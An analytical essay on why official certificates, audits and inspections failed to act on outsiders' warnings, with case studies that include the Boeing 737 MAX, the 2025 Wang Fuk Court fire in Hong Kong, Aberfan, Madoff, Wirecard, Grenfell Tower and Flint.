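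Boeing did test how pilots would respond, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the simulator tests had reproduced only the movement of the tail. They left out the several alarms and the disruption to other instruments that a broken sensor would also cause. In 2016 Boeing also raised the limit on how far the software could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the "major" rating.

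In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020). On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to work out what was happening.

Some people at Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption years before the certificate. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing did not give this finding to the FAA, although employees authorised to act for the regulator knew about it. In 2015 one such employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure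 of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about the software. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

By the end of 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts had estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying until the second crash. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts.

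The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its verdicts may be somewhat partisan. The simulator result and the internal emails are harder to discount because they are documented. Boeing said it had cooperated with the committee and learned "many hard lessons".

An outsider reading the type certificate could not have known about any of this. The FAA could not fully judge the risk either, because it relied on the company's own employees to report problems.

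### When the engineers' theory is wrong

The sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters in the 1970s and found that unheeded warnings had come before them. Another sociologist, John Downer, argues that a certificate can also be wrong when nobody has ignored a warning. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes "epistemic accidents", which happen because engineers hold a belief that is logical and well founded but turns out to be false.

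His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, about 18 feet of the roof and upper walls tore off an older Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands. A flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the aircraft's skin to fail safely. Metal straps divided it into panels about 10 inches square, and a crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, so that a small flap opened and let the air out. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches.

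In the Aloha aircraft, salt water had seeped between the layers of metal, and small fatigue cracks had formed at many neighbouring rivets. These cracks joined into one long tear that ran past the straps. The engineers had considered how a single crack would spread, but not how many small ones could link up.

Downer argues that certified assessments can be wrong because a test never reproduces the world exactly. Engineers must decide which differences between the test and real use matter, and they rely on the theory they are testing to decide. A laboratory could therefore repeat its work perfectly and still miss the hazard. Downer expects accidents caused by a mistaken belief to be more common in highly innovative technology, and to recur until engineers revise the belief. Engineers also learn something from each accident that they could not have learned by rechecking their calculations.

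Companies could use this argument as an excuse, since any company can say after a disaster that nobody could have known. One test is whether contrary evidence already existed. For the 737 MAX, Boeing had such evidence from its own simulator. At Brumadinho, the brittleness of the tailings may fit Downer's description, but the low factor of safety and the bad instruments do not.

Even the Aloha case had a possible outside warning. A passenger told NTSB investigators that she had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but had not mentioned it to the crew. She would not have needed to understand metal fatigue better than Boeing did to get the aircraft inspected. An outsider can sometimes notice a visible problem that experts, relying on their theory, have no reason to look for.

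### Audit as reassurance, and the case for inspection

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power criticizes auditing more generally. He argues that it spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s faster than evidence that it worked. Auditors often check an organization's control systems and records instead of the activity itself. The organization responds by producing records that are easy to audit, and people take comfort from the audit. When something goes wrong, they blame the particular auditor and ask for more auditing. Power calls audits "rituals of verification" for this reason.

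The ordinary system in Gujarat comes close to his description. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, yet the audits continued, and the regulator's review of the reports was mostly a formality. The plants went to court to end the requirement, complaining that the regulator did not follow up on the audits. In Brazil, the journalist Cristina Serra makes a similar complaint about the oversight of mining. She told Costa's colleagues at the state broadcaster that officials accept companies' documents without visiting the site.

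Power interprets how institutions behave but does not measure how often audits fail. The Gujarat experiment is also evidence against concluding from his work that audits cannot be improved. The forms, the pollutants and many of the audit firms stayed the same, but the reports became much more accurate once auditors had a reason to report truthfully.

Good evidence shows that inspections can prevent harm. California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) compares 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. It reports that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The inspectors were public employees who visited the workplaces in person,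 and the firms neither chose nor paid them.

Inspections can find and fix real faults without reducing accidents. In a Norwegian experiment that Stein Fosser published in 1992, researchers randomly assigned about 204,000 cars to yearly inspections, a single inspection or none. The inspected cars were in better condition but had about as many accidents as the others. A likely reason is that mechanical defects cause only a small share of crashes, and most of the danger comes from other causes, mainly how people drive.

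## The Wang Fuk Court fire: complaints answered with certificates

For more than a year, residents of Wang Fuk Court, a government-subsidised estate of eight tower blocks in Hong Kong, complained to officials about fire hazards in the renovation of their homes. Officials replied that the scaffold netting had a certificate, that inspectors had seen nobody smoking and that the scaffolding was intact. On 26 November 2025 a fire spread through seven of the blocks and killed 168 people.

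The flat owners had chosen Prestige Construction and Engineering as the contractor for the HK$336 million project, and Will Power Architects was the consultant. After the fire, the government appointed an independent committee, led by judge David Lok, that heard 80 witnesses in 30 sessions (Chen, *‘Litany of failures’ blamed as Hong Kong’s Tai Po fire inquiry concludes*, 2026). The committee could not compel testimony, and neither company gave oral evidence, so the evidence about their conduct comes largely from documents, messages and a subcontractor.

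The committee's report, released on 29 October 2026, concluded that a cigarette probably started the fire, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong leader John Lee apologises for deadly Tai Po fire* (2026). Apps writes that burning rubbish on a low roof ignited the netting at about 2.58 pm, and that the flames reached the top of the building in less than a minute.

Three public bodies handled most of the complaints described below. The Labour Department enforces safety at work. The Fire Services Department fights fires and oversees alarms and other fire equipment. The Housing Bureau's Independent Checking Unit oversees building work on subsidised estates, which are outside the Buildings Department's remit. RTHK (2026) reports that the unit's former head told the inquiry that, before the fire, the unit inspected sites only after someone had complained.

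### The netting complaint

In September 2024 the Labour Department received an emailed complaint about the renovation that mentioned the netting. According to The Standard, the department replied on 4 October that the nets were mainly meant to limit how far objects could fall, and that its construction site rules set no fire standard for them. The statement about the rules was false. RTHK's *Officials 'failed to spot Wang Fuk netting mismatch'* (2026) reports that Lam Sau-ching, the safety officer who wrote the reply, admitted at the inquiry that the law did cover fire resistance.

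After someone complained that the reply was wrong, the department wrote again on 4 December. This time it said that staff had looked at the netting's certificates during inspections and that a related document showed the netting met the code of practice for bamboo scaffolding.

The department had also described the fire risk from the nets as "relatively low". After the fire, it said it had meant that no welding or other hot work was being done on the outside of the buildings. But residents had been complaining since July 2024 that workers were smoking on the site (Shi, 2026, *Hearing uncovers evidence about Tai Po blaze*). The department had received a complaint about the nets and others about the smoking, but it apparently did not consider the smoking when it judged the fire risk from the nets.

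The department's answer about the certificates may still have been correct in 2024, because the evidence about cheap netting concerns nets that Prestige bought the following year. If the original nets were fire-resistant, a laboratory test in response to the first email would have cleared them, and the resident's warning would have been a false alarm.

### New netting and an old report

Two typhoons damaged the nets in July and September 2025. A subcontractor reported that Prestige then told it to buy cheaper netting without fire retardant. The saving was small, according to Apps.

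In November the Labour Department asked Prestige for documents covering the new nets. Prestige sent the same test report it had supplied the year before. China Daily (2026) reports that Lam read the test results but not the date, and that she said staff lacked the expertise to verify whether such a document was authentic. RTHK dates the certificates to January 2024, while the South China Morning Post dates the report to July 2024. On either date, the report was more than a year older than the netting it supposedly covered, so it provided no new evidence about the nets.

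The Independent Checking Unit went further and tried to burn the netting, but it had told Will Power in advance that it would check the nets. Prestige immediately had its subcontractor order fire-retardant netting for delivery before the inspectors arrived. The committee's lawyers later called this small purchase a "facade", according to The Standard's *Wang Fuk Court hearing completed*.

On 28 October an inspector held a lighter to a piece of net. Shi reports that the unit's film shows the net catching fire after about 15 seconds and burning for roughly 10 more before someone blew it out. Even so, the inspectors appeared to believe it was fire-retardant. The contractor and the owners' corporation also had videos of the test, but these did not show the net burning, and the committee's lead counsel, Victor Dawes, suspected someone had edited them.

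Andy Ku, a senior surveyor at the unit, admitted that it had not followed up on the burning sample. According to TVB News' *Wang Fuk Court hearing revealed Housing Bureau failed to follow up* (2026), he testified that later tests indicated the net would not burn and that the bureau relied on certificates to decide whether netting met the standard. Under questioning, he admitted learning afterwards that the certificate was fake.

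A lighter is a crude test, so the film did not prove that the netting was illegal. But it conflicted with the certificate, and the unit chose to trust the certificate. The unit had 29 days before the fire to ask a laboratory to test a piece of the same net.

One complainant, Kong, testified that the unit had visited in late October and found only minor problems, such as holes in the netting. He complained about the nets again. China Daily (2026) reports that the unit promised further follow-up on 24 November, two days before the fire.

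### The smoking complaint

On 20 July 2025 (the year is from TVB News' *Labour dept admits no follow-up on smoking complaints before deadly fire*), a resident emailed the Labour Department photographs of workers smoking on the scaffolding. According to The Standard, the department referred the complaint that day to the Fire Services Department, which replied two days later that the matter was outside its jurisdiction. A Labour Department officer then inspected the site, found nobody smoking and closed the case.

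The department concluded that the complaint was "not justified". Lam told the inquiry that officers used this phrase when they could not see evidence for a complaint during an inspection. Officers had found cigarette butts but could not tell whether workers or residents had dropped them. Lee Shu-wun, a barrister for the committee, suggested to her that workers may still have been smoking, and she agreed. A resident who is told that a complaint was "not justified" will probably think officials found it to be false, and the next officer who opens the file might think the same.

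The department made 16 or 17 inspections, depending on the account, and none caught a worker smoking. After the fire, police read the contractor's internal chat groups and found more than 80 recorded instances of smoking, or more than one a week.

The value of those inspections depends on how likely an officer was to catch someone smoking. If workers smoked regularly and an officer had a 10% chance of seeing it on each visit, sixteen visits would all find nothing about 19% of the time, so a clean record would be fairly good evidence against regular smoking. If workers put out their cigarettes when an officer arrived, the chance per visit might be only 1%. Sixteen visits would then all find nothing about 85% of the time, and a clean record would be very weak evidence. The department responded to the complaints by inspecting every month instead of every one to two months, but in the second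 case extra visits of the same kind would hardly have helped.

The resident's photographs were better evidence because they did not depend on an officer arriving at the right moment. ISS, the estate's property management company, also had written records of workers smoking. The Labour Department could have asked for those records or looked for cigarette butts on parts of the scaffolding that residents did not use.

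Catching a worker smoking might not have led to a prosecution. Lam testified that the department could act only when someone smoked beside dangerous materials. In a letter to Prestige, the department asked the firm to take measures to prohibit smoking only if it used flammable liquids or other things that could cause a fire hazard. Residents were already reporting such materials when they complained about the netting and the window boards. If officials had established that these were flammable, the complaint about smoking would have been much stronger.

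### The foam board complaint

Workers had covered residents' windows with boards of expanded polystyrene, a plastic foam, to protect the glass from falling debris. Prestige told officials that the boards were for temporary use, but it left them up for more than a year. A resident complained through the government's 1823 hotline that they were combustible. The complaint then went through these steps in the autumn before the fire:

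1. The hotline sent it to the scheme that handles mandatory building inspections.
2. By 16 October, the Housing Authority had told the resident that questions about flammable materials belonged with the Buildings Department.
3. A member of staff advised that, because the flat was in subsidised housing, the complaint should go to the Independent Checking Unit.
4. The unit passed it to the Labour Department on the grounds that it involved bamboo scaffolding.
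5. On 23 October the Labour Department inspected the scaffolding, found it intact and ruled the complaint invalid.
6. On 11 November Lam told the unit that her department had dealt with the case, but listed damaged bamboo, dust and the netting's fire resistance as matters for the unit to follow up.

The resident received no advice about the foam. Lam maintained that her department was responsible only for the scaffolding.

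Hong Kong had no safety standard for temporary window protection before the fire, so officials could not have answered this complaint by pointing to a fire certificate. The Labour Department instead gave a finding about the condition of the scaffolding, which had no bearing on the resident's claim that the boards beside it were flammable.

The last step also shows that the Labour Department had some concern about the netting. Lam referred the question of the netting's fire resistance to the checking unit in the same month that her department accepted the old test report.

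Departments may have legal reasons for keeping to narrow remits, but at the inquiry these officials disagreed about what the remits were. According to HKFP's *‘Not good enough’* (2026), Ku said in written evidence that the law did not regulate foam boards because they were temporary materials. Karen Cheung of the Buildings Department said that covering windows so extensively broke rules on natural light and ventilation. Ku said he had consulted a colleague, Tse Kam-ming, about the boards. Tse did not remember advising him and called it "unacceptable" to dismiss the danger after the Grenfell Tower fire.

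An assistant director of the Fire Services Department testified that flammable boards, netting and smoking on building sites were outside the department's remit. His chief, Andy Yeung, contradicted him two days later and accepted that the department should be the "ultimate gatekeeper" against fire risks. The hearing also established that fire and building authorities both had statutory powers over the polystyrene boards, as RTHK's *Close communication key among govt depts, probe hears* (2026) reports.

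### The vacuum and the deceit

The committee concluded that "no government department took effective ownership" of various fire safety issues and that complaints about fire hazards "fell into a vacuum". It held Prestige and Will Power primarily responsible and four departments partly responsible.

In July, the government's counsel, Jenkin Suen, had attributed the fire to the "deceit, inaction and deliberate omission" of contractors who exploited the trust that officials placed in private firms. Wong (2026), in *Deceitful firms mostly to blame for deadly Tai Po blaze*, reports that Suen admitted weaknesses, including too much reliance on professionals to regulate themselves, but argued that these were not the primary causes and that the rules had developed in response to public demands for simpler procedures and lower costs. Suen also did not accept that there was a regulatory vacuum, according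 to RTHK's *Wang Fuk blaze was 'preventable and foreseeable'* (2026).

Dawes agreed that the two companies deserved the strongest condemnation, but he also assigned the government "a share of responsibility" for running what he called an "honour system" (Wong, 2026, *Tai Po fire*).

There is considerable evidence of the deceit. After the fire broke out, the netting subcontractor sent a voice message asking others to coordinate their statements because the nets were not fire-retardant. Prestige, Will Power and seven individuals face at least 25 criminal charges, including manslaughter and conspiracy to defraud. The Buildings Department filed another 259 charges in September 2026 over defective materials and poor supervision of the repairs, according to CNA's *Hong Kong’s Buildings Department files 259 charges over repair works* (2026).

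Suen's argument does much less to explain why officials failed to discover the deceit. Wong and Ma write in *Tai Po fire* that inspectors had not foreseen that engineering firms would collude to mislead them. But residents had told officials that something was wrong, and officials could have checked those claims without foreseeing a conspiracy.

### Which cheap check would have exposed it

Officials had several checks available that relied less on the contractor's word:

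| Check | What it could have exposed | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the new test report with the one on file | Prestige had sent the same report for different nets | A forged report with a new date |
| Phone the laboratory | A forged report | A genuine report for other netting |
| Send netting like the burning sample to a laboratory | Netting that failed the standard | Good netting supplied for the test |
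| Arrive without notice and sample several floors | Cheap netting on the scaffold | Good netting on every floor sampled |
| Ask the property manager for its records | Workers smoking on the site | Missing or withheld records |

Comparing the two reports would have taken minutes. A repeated report does not prove fraud, because a supplier may sell the same product for years, but the repetition would have given officials a reason to ask for the invoices and delivery notes for the new nets. Lam agreed that a more careful check could have revealed the problem.

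Officials could also have phoned the laboratory. Murphy Yuen, the Labour Department's chief occupational safety officer, testified that officers could do this if a certificate looked suspicious. His staff could have consulted the Housing Department's list of approved laboratories, but they relied on the contractor's integrity. He told the inquiry that if contractors were determined to trick them, officials could only refer the case to law enforcement. But if the fake certificate Ku mentioned was the one the Labour Department received in 2024, a call then could have exposed Prestige a year before the fire.

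Lee worried that enquiries to laboratories would come too late, and he may have been right about the resubmitted report, which Prestige sent only days before the fire. Officials would have struggled to replace the netting on eight towers in that time, though stopping work would at least have kept workers from smoking on the scaffold.

The unannounced visit was the best of these checks because it would have tested the netting that was actually hanging. Prestige's rush to buy fire-retardant nets suggests it thought an inspection might find the cheap ones. Suen argued that random checks were not enough to detect organised deception, but the October check failed partly because it was announced in advance. He also defended the advance notice by saying the Buildings Department gave it too. Cheung, from that department, testified that it warned contractors before an inspection prompted by a complaint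 only when it needed their help to collect samples.

If as much of the netting was flammable in October as in the samples tested after the fire, testing six random pieces from each block would very probably have revealed the problem. At the price guessed earlier, testing all eight blocks would have cost HK$160,000, or about 0.05% of the renovation budget.

The Standard's *Govt rejects sole blame for deadly Wang Fuk Court fire* reports that Suen cited the checking unit's burning tests in the government's defence. But the net caught fire in one of them, so officials already had physical evidence that should have made them doubt the certificate.

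Choosing the right check is much easier after a disaster. The Labour Department also had other dangers to deal with, and its inspections at Wang Fuk Court led to six improvement notices and three prosecutions for unsafe work at height. Laboratory tests of every net in Hong Kong might have seemed excessive in 2024. But none of this excuses the failure to read a date or the decision to announce an inspection, because avoiding either mistake would have taken almost no effort.

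Better netting alone would not have made the estate safe. The fire alarms were off in seven of the eight blocks, and smoke got into the escape routes through stairwell windows that workers had removed to reach the scaffolding. A slower fire might still have killed people, though residents would probably have had more time to get out.

### Changes to complaint handling

Departments began changing their procedures during the inquiry. The Standard (2026) reports that the Independent Checking Unit now makes unannounced visits and can take unresolved disputes to the deputy director of the Fire Services Department. The Labour Department will count circumstantial evidence, such as cigarette butts, towards finding a complaint justified. It also plans to use drones, according to HKFP (2026).

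In April the Fire Services Department announced that it would refer complaints outside its remit to the most suitable department, with the complainant's consent. If that department objects, senior managers will have to settle the matter, as Wong and Chen explain in *‘Regulatory vacuum’*.

When the committee's report came out in October, Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, apologised and the housing secretary resigned. Lee promised to overhaul the complaint mechanism, set up a central data system and create a bureau to support building maintenance, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong reveals findings of probe into deadly residential fire* (2026). A steering committee under the chief secretary will oversee the reforms.

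A shared record could help if it lets an officer judging the fire risk from netting see the complaints about smoking. The rule on disputed referrals would help when a department refuses a complaint, as the Fire Services Department did with the photographs of smokers. It might not have helped with the foam boards, because the Labour Department accepted that referral, inspected the scaffolding and closed the case, so there may have been no objection for senior managers to settle. To prevent a repeat, the new mechanism would have to keep a complaint open until someone had examined the hazard the resident reported.

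## What other inquiries found about outsiders who warned

British authorities answered outsiders' warnings with assurances long before the Hong Kong fire. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the official inquiries into three disasters. In 1966 a heap of coal-mining waste slid onto a school in the Welsh village of Aberfan. In 1968 an express train hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing at Hixon, in Staffordshire. In 1973 a fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, killed 50 people.

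In Turner's model, an organization starts with certain beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. During an "incubation period", which may last for years, events that conflict with those beliefs build up, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. Then an incident shows that the beliefs were wrong, and the disaster follows immediately. After the rescue, an inquiry explains what went wrong and people revise their beliefs. *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, quotes him as arguing that one person's mistake is rarely enough to cause a disaster in an area people thought secure, and that such a disaster also takes time and the resources of a large organization.

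Turner later studied 84 British inquiry reports. Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, lists the reasons Turner gave for danger going unnoticed: people make false assumptions, struggle with complicated information, are unsure what the rules require, or are reluctant to fear the worst.

One of those false assumptions is that outsiders have nothing to add. At both Aberfan and Hixon, people outside the responsible organization had foreseen the danger. The lorry that the train hit at Hixon belonged to a haulage firm that had already written to British Railways about a narrow escape at another automatic crossing, and the railway had rebuffed it. In each case the staff assumed they knew the hazard better than an outsider could. They usually did know more about mines or railways in general, but they hadn't necessarily examined the specific danger the outsider was worried about.

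Turner put only part of the blame on the people who receive warnings. Tombs (1990) quotes his view that disasters arise when people with the power to act do not get the relevant information in time and "in a form which it is possible for them to use".

### The Aberfan tip

The National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines, piled waste from the local colliery on the mountainside above Aberfan. It started the seventh heap, Tip 7, in 1958, on top of springs shown on published maps. On 21 October 1966, after three weeks of heavy rain, part of the tip turned to slurry and ran down into the village, killing 144 people, 116 of them children.

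The danger had been developing since before Tip 7 existed. In 1939 about 180,000 tons of waste slid across a main road at Cilfynydd, five miles away. An engineer at the company that owned the tip then wrote a memorandum about such slides. *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016) reports that the tribunal that investigated the disaster thought following the engineer's advice would probably have prevented it, but that the memorandum was put in a drawer and forgotten until 1965. Another tip above the village slid about 500 metres in 1944. Tip 7 itself slipped in 1963, leaving a hole that a union official estimated at 80 to 90 yards wide.

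Merthyr Tydfil's borough council, which had its own engineers, wrote to the Board several times. In 1963 the deputy borough engineer headed his letters "Danger from coal slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". In 1964 a councillor, Mrs Williams, told the planning committee, "If the tip moved it could threaten the whole school." Hansard (1967) records that both warnings came up in the House of Commons debate on the tribunal's findings.

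No law dealt with the safety of tips, so the Board had no certificate to cite in response to these warnings and relied on its reputation for expertise. In 1950 it told the borough engineer that it was constantly checking the tips. Alderman Tudor, a local politician, raised the subject at a meeting with the Board and later told the tribunal why he had accepted the answer: "As a layman I could not argue with him."

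The Board's area civil engineer and area mechanical engineer were feuding, and neither inspected the tip, although the mechanical engineer claimed to have done so after the council complained, according to the British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*. An inspection would have required little skill. The Board's own expert witness agreed that any proper investigation would have revealed the 1963 slip. Two witnesses, using a dead tree as a marker, judged that the foot of the tip moved 20 to 30 feet downhill in its last six months.

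The outsiders were only partly right. Most of their complaints were about wet slurry and flooding. After the 1963 slip the Board stopped putting wet tailings on Tip 7, which seemed to solve much of the problem, but it went on adding ordinary waste. Turner calls this kind of problem a "decoy", because dealing with it distracts people from a greater danger. Nearly all the witnesses told the tribunal they had never imagined a slide could reach the village, so Mrs Williams's warning was unusual.

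Some people suspected that the Board ignored the warnings because it had nowhere else to put the waste and might have had to close the pit. The tribunal did not find enough evidence for this. It blamed the Board but described the people involved as "not villains but decent men". If the tribunal was right, an organization can ignore a good warning without any dishonest motive.

### Madoff, Wirecard and Grenfell Tower

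In three later cases, outsiders faced official assessments more formal than the Coal Board's assurances. Bernard Madoff, a New York fund manager, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined his business several times before he confessed in December 2008. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after announcing that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, was covered in combustible cladding during a renovation and burned in June 2017, killing 72 people.

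| | Madoff | Wirecard | Grenfell Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' warning | His returns were impossible, and he was probably running a Ponzi scheme | The company was inventing sales and profits | The landlord neglected fire safety, and people would die |
| Official assessment | SEC examinations that found no fraud | Clean audit opinions every year up to the 2018 accounts | Fire risk assessments and a completion certificate for the renovation |
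| Who checked | SEC staff, many of them inexperienced | The company's auditor, EY | An assessor hired by the landlord, and the council's building inspectors |
| What they missed | Madoff was not making the trades he reported | The bank balances were false | The cladding and insulation could burn |

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, sent the SEC versions of his case against Madoff in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. For example, Madoff claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, counted six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, including Markopolos's.

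The SEC responded to the warnings with two investigations and three examinations. It never confirmed with an independent third party that Madoff was trading, although Kotz's experts considered this the most important step. In 1992, staff wanted records from the central depository for shares but got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but never sent it because they decided that reviewing the reply would take too long.

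SEC staff twice received an answer that should have alarmed them. One official wrote to an institution that Madoff said he used to settle trades, and learned that his account had shown no activity during the period in question. The official did not follow this up, and the examiners said they never saw the reply. The staff investigating Markopolos's 2005 submission asked whether Madoff held any options on a particular date, were told he did not, and did not follow that up either.

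These replies didn't fit the questions the staff were trying to answer. The examiners were looking for front-running, which means trading ahead of customers' orders, and the investigators spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. Kotz found no evidence that personal connections or pressure from senior officials had influenced the work. In his full report, he also found that the staff gave Markopolos's analysis less weight because he was neither an employee of Madoff nor one of his investors, which is very close to what Turner described. Yet Markopolos understood options, so he was better placed to spot the fraud than most of Madoff's investors were.

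The failed examinations also made later warnings less believable. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. But an examination that never tests whether trades took place will probably end the same way for an honest fund as for a Ponzi scheme, so passing it is almost no evidence that the trades were real (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

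German authorities investigated people who warned about Wirecard. Dan McCrum of the Financial Times began publishing doubts about the company's accounts in 2015. In 2016 anonymous short sellers using the name Zatarra accused it of crimes including money laundering. Short sellers profit when a share price falls. In 2019 the newspaper published evidence of faked business, drawing on internal company documents. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, responded by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. It also filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists after the company collapsed.

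BaFin had some reason to be suspicious of short sellers, who can make money from a false rumour if enough people believe it. An accusation from one therefore deserves less trust than the same accusation from someone with nothing to gain. However, short sellers also lose money if the company turns out to be sound and its shares rise. A bank could also confirm whether it held Wirecard's money, whatever the short sellers' motives.

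After Wirecard collapsed, the Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard, and had not asked a Singapore bank directly about money the bank supposedly held. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard had hired another firm, KPMG, in October 2019 to examine the allegations. KPMG could not establish that much of the disputed business was real. When EY finally tried to confirm the balances with two banks in the Philippines, the banks replied that the documents were false. EY blamed an elaborate fraud and argued that even a thorough audit may not uncover one. That is true of some frauds, but confirming a balance directly with the bank is an ordinary audit procedure.

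The warnings at Grenfell Tower were more about the landlord than the cladding. Two local men, Edward Daffarn and Francis O'Connor, wrote a blog called the Grenfell Action Group. They complained about problems including access for fire engines, fire safety equipment and electrical faults. In November 2016 they predicted that only a fire with serious loss of life would expose how badly the tenant management organisation ran its buildings. The council's solicitor had earlier sent O'Connor a letter accusing him of defamation and harassment.

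The organisation that managed Grenfell Tower relied on fire risk assessments by a consultant, Carl Stokes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found in its final report, published in September 2024, that he had misrepresented his qualifications and was not equipped to assess such a large and complex building. The fire brigade had raised concerns about his competence, but the organisation kept relying on him. It also fell far behind on the repairs his assessments called for, and regarded some residents who complained as troublemakers. The council's building inspectors issued a completion certificate for the renovation in July 2016, although the new walls did not comply with the building regulations.

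The Grenfell bloggers did not know that the cladding was dangerous, whereas residents at Wang Fuk Court complained about the materials that later burned. If the Grenfell landlord had investigated only the faults the bloggers reported, residents might have had a better chance of escaping, but the cladding would probably have stayed up. The bloggers' warnings were more useful as evidence that the landlord's fire safety work was unreliable, and therefore that its assessments needed an independent check.

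### Flint and the Citicorp Center

Outsiders sometimes do persuade an organization to act. In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from the Flint River without treating it to keep it from corroding lead pipes. Residents complained about the water for well over a year. Officials answered that it met the federal standard, which allows no more than 10% of sampled homes to have lead above 15 parts per billion. In the official tests from the first half of 2015, the 90th-percentile reading was 11 parts per billion, but officials had left out two high readings that would have raised it above the limit.

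Researchers from Virginia Tech, led by the engineer Marc Edwards, sent testing kits to residents and got a figure of about 25. Then Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, looked for lead in children's blood. Blood lead tends to rise in summer, so she compared the same months of 2013 and 2015. In her published results, the share of young children with elevated lead rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. It rose to 10.6% in the neighbourhoods with the most lead in their water, but did not change significantly outside the city.

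She announced her first results at a press conference on 24 September 2015. A state spokesman complained of "near-hysteria", and the health department said its own figures did not show the same rise. Within days, the Detroit Free Press analysed the state's figures and found that they supported her results. State officials rechecked their data and agreed. Flint went back to its old water supply on 16 October.

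Researchers still disagree about how much harm Flint's water did. Gómez and colleagues (2018), in *Blood Lead Levels of Children in Flint, Michigan*, found that the increase in children's lead levels was small compared with their long decline, and similar to a fluctuation a few years earlier. This does not vindicate the official water tests, because the river water was corroding lead pipes regardless of how much it affected the average child.

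The Citicorp Center case is more doubtful. This 59-storey Manhattan tower, completed in 1977, stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. New York's building code required engineers to consider wind blowing straight at each face, but not diagonally at the corners. In 1978 Diane Hartley, an engineering student at Princeton, calculated that diagonal winds would produce higher stresses. She asked the structural engineer's firm, which told her, rightly or wrongly, that the building was sound.

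William LeMessurier, the chief structural engineer, remembered a call from a male student. Lee DeCarolis, who had studied architecture in New Jersey, later came forward as the likely caller, so it is unclear whose question, if either, led LeMessurier to redo his calculations. He found that diagonal winds increased the force in some of the braces by 40%. He had also recently learned that the builders had bolted joints he had meant them to weld. He estimated that a storm of the kind that hits New York about once every 16 years could bring down the tower if a power cut disabled the device that steadied it. Welders strengthened the joints at night over the following months. The public did not hear the full story until Joe Morgenstern told it in the New Yorker in 1995.

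LeMessurier may have been wrong about the diagonal winds. Researchers at the measurement institute NIST reanalysed the tower using modern methods and reported in 2019 that diagonal winds were less demanding than winds blowing straight at a face. They suggested reassessing whether the repair had been necessary. An organization can be praised for acting on an outsider's warning that was mistaken. Repairing the tower may still have been the right decision in 1978, given what LeMessurier's calculations showed and how many people a collapse could have killed.

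### What the successful senders had

Hanna-Attisha, a Flint paediatrician, had medical standing, a public platform and no obvious financial interest in the result. None of these can be essential to being heeded, because Hartley and DeCarolis were students asking questions in private. Publicity is not enough either, since the Financial Times had a far larger audience than Hanna-Attisha and Wirecard still survived its reporting for five years.

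Her evidence also differed from the residents' complaints. Officials could answer a complaint about brown water by pointing to their own tests, but those tests did not explain why more children had lead in their blood. By comparing the same months, she had already accounted for seasonal changes, the most obvious innocent explanation. The state could also have checked her claim against its own records within days.

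Markopolos had some of these advantages too. His submission was specific, and the SEC had the power to obtain the trading records that would have settled the matter. But understanding his argument required knowing how options markets work, and the staff who read it did not know enough to see its importance. They also turned down his offers of more evidence. LeMessurier, by contrast, could understand a question about wind loads without help and do the calculation himself.

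In both successful cases, someone who understood the claim went back to the underlying numbers. Officials in Flint did this only under public pressure, while LeMessurier did it voluntarily, although he had much to lose if the answer was bad. Two cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but they suggest that whether a warning succeeds depends heavily on who receives it, which the sender often can't control.

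### The warnings that inquiries never see

Inquiries are a biased source of evidence about warnings. Governments set them up after disasters, so the warnings they find tend to be ones that came true, not ones that officials were right to ignore. The sociologist Charles Perrow similarly said that accident investigations "examine only systems that failed" (quoted in *Barry Turner*).

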